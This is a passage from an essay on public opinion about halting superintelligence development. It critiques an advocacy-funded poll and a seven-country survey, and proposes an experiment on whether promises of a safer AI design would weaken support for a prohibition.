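These results call for some caution. The institute that paid for the poll was campaigning for the policy it asked about. The press release doesn't give the number of people polled or the exact wording of the questions, and wording can make a large difference when most respondents have probably thought little about superintelligence. The release also quotes Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow from the 5% figure, because the other 95% could include people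 who have no opinion and people who oppose unregulated development but still want their country to get there first under some rules.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an independent study of seven countries, also found broad support for regulating AI. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation, public authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. They were not asked to choose between a halt and a safer design, so the results show only general support for limits.

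The 64% also oppose superintelligence on a condition, which is that they do so only until it is safe. If it becomes safe, they should change their minds, and the policy would be working as intended. The danger is that they change their minds too early, after hearing a confident announcement about a design that nobody has tested at full scale.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the prospect of safer AI could weaken support for limits. In the seven-country study, people who considered AI a high risk were more supportive of regulation, so news that lowered their estimate of the risk might also lower their support. But the study compared different people at one time and didn't test how such news affects someone who hears it. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference to support for regulation in the study, so a company's promise that its AI is safe might have less effect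 than the same promise from an independent scientist, whom the public has more reason to believe.

An experiment could directly test whether the prospect of safer AI weakens support for limits. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a suitable method for a different question. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a technology company in ten years' time and believing that its largest model had subjective experiences. Some were told that there were safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some that there were none, and the rest were given no information about safeguards. All then said how strongly they supported or opposed the project. The answers can't settle whether a safer design weakens support for a halt, because the safeguards would protect the AI rather than people, and supporting one project is not the same as opposing limits.

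In a version for this debate, researchers could tell all participants about the danger of losing control of AI, tell only some about Scientist AI, and then ask everyone whether they supported a prohibition on superintelligence. To separate the effects of different promises, they could tell one group that the design was finished, another that it was ten years away, and a third that specialized tools could provide most of the benefits. The most worrying result would be a large drop in support among people told the design was ten years away, because they would be giving up protection long before a replacement existed.
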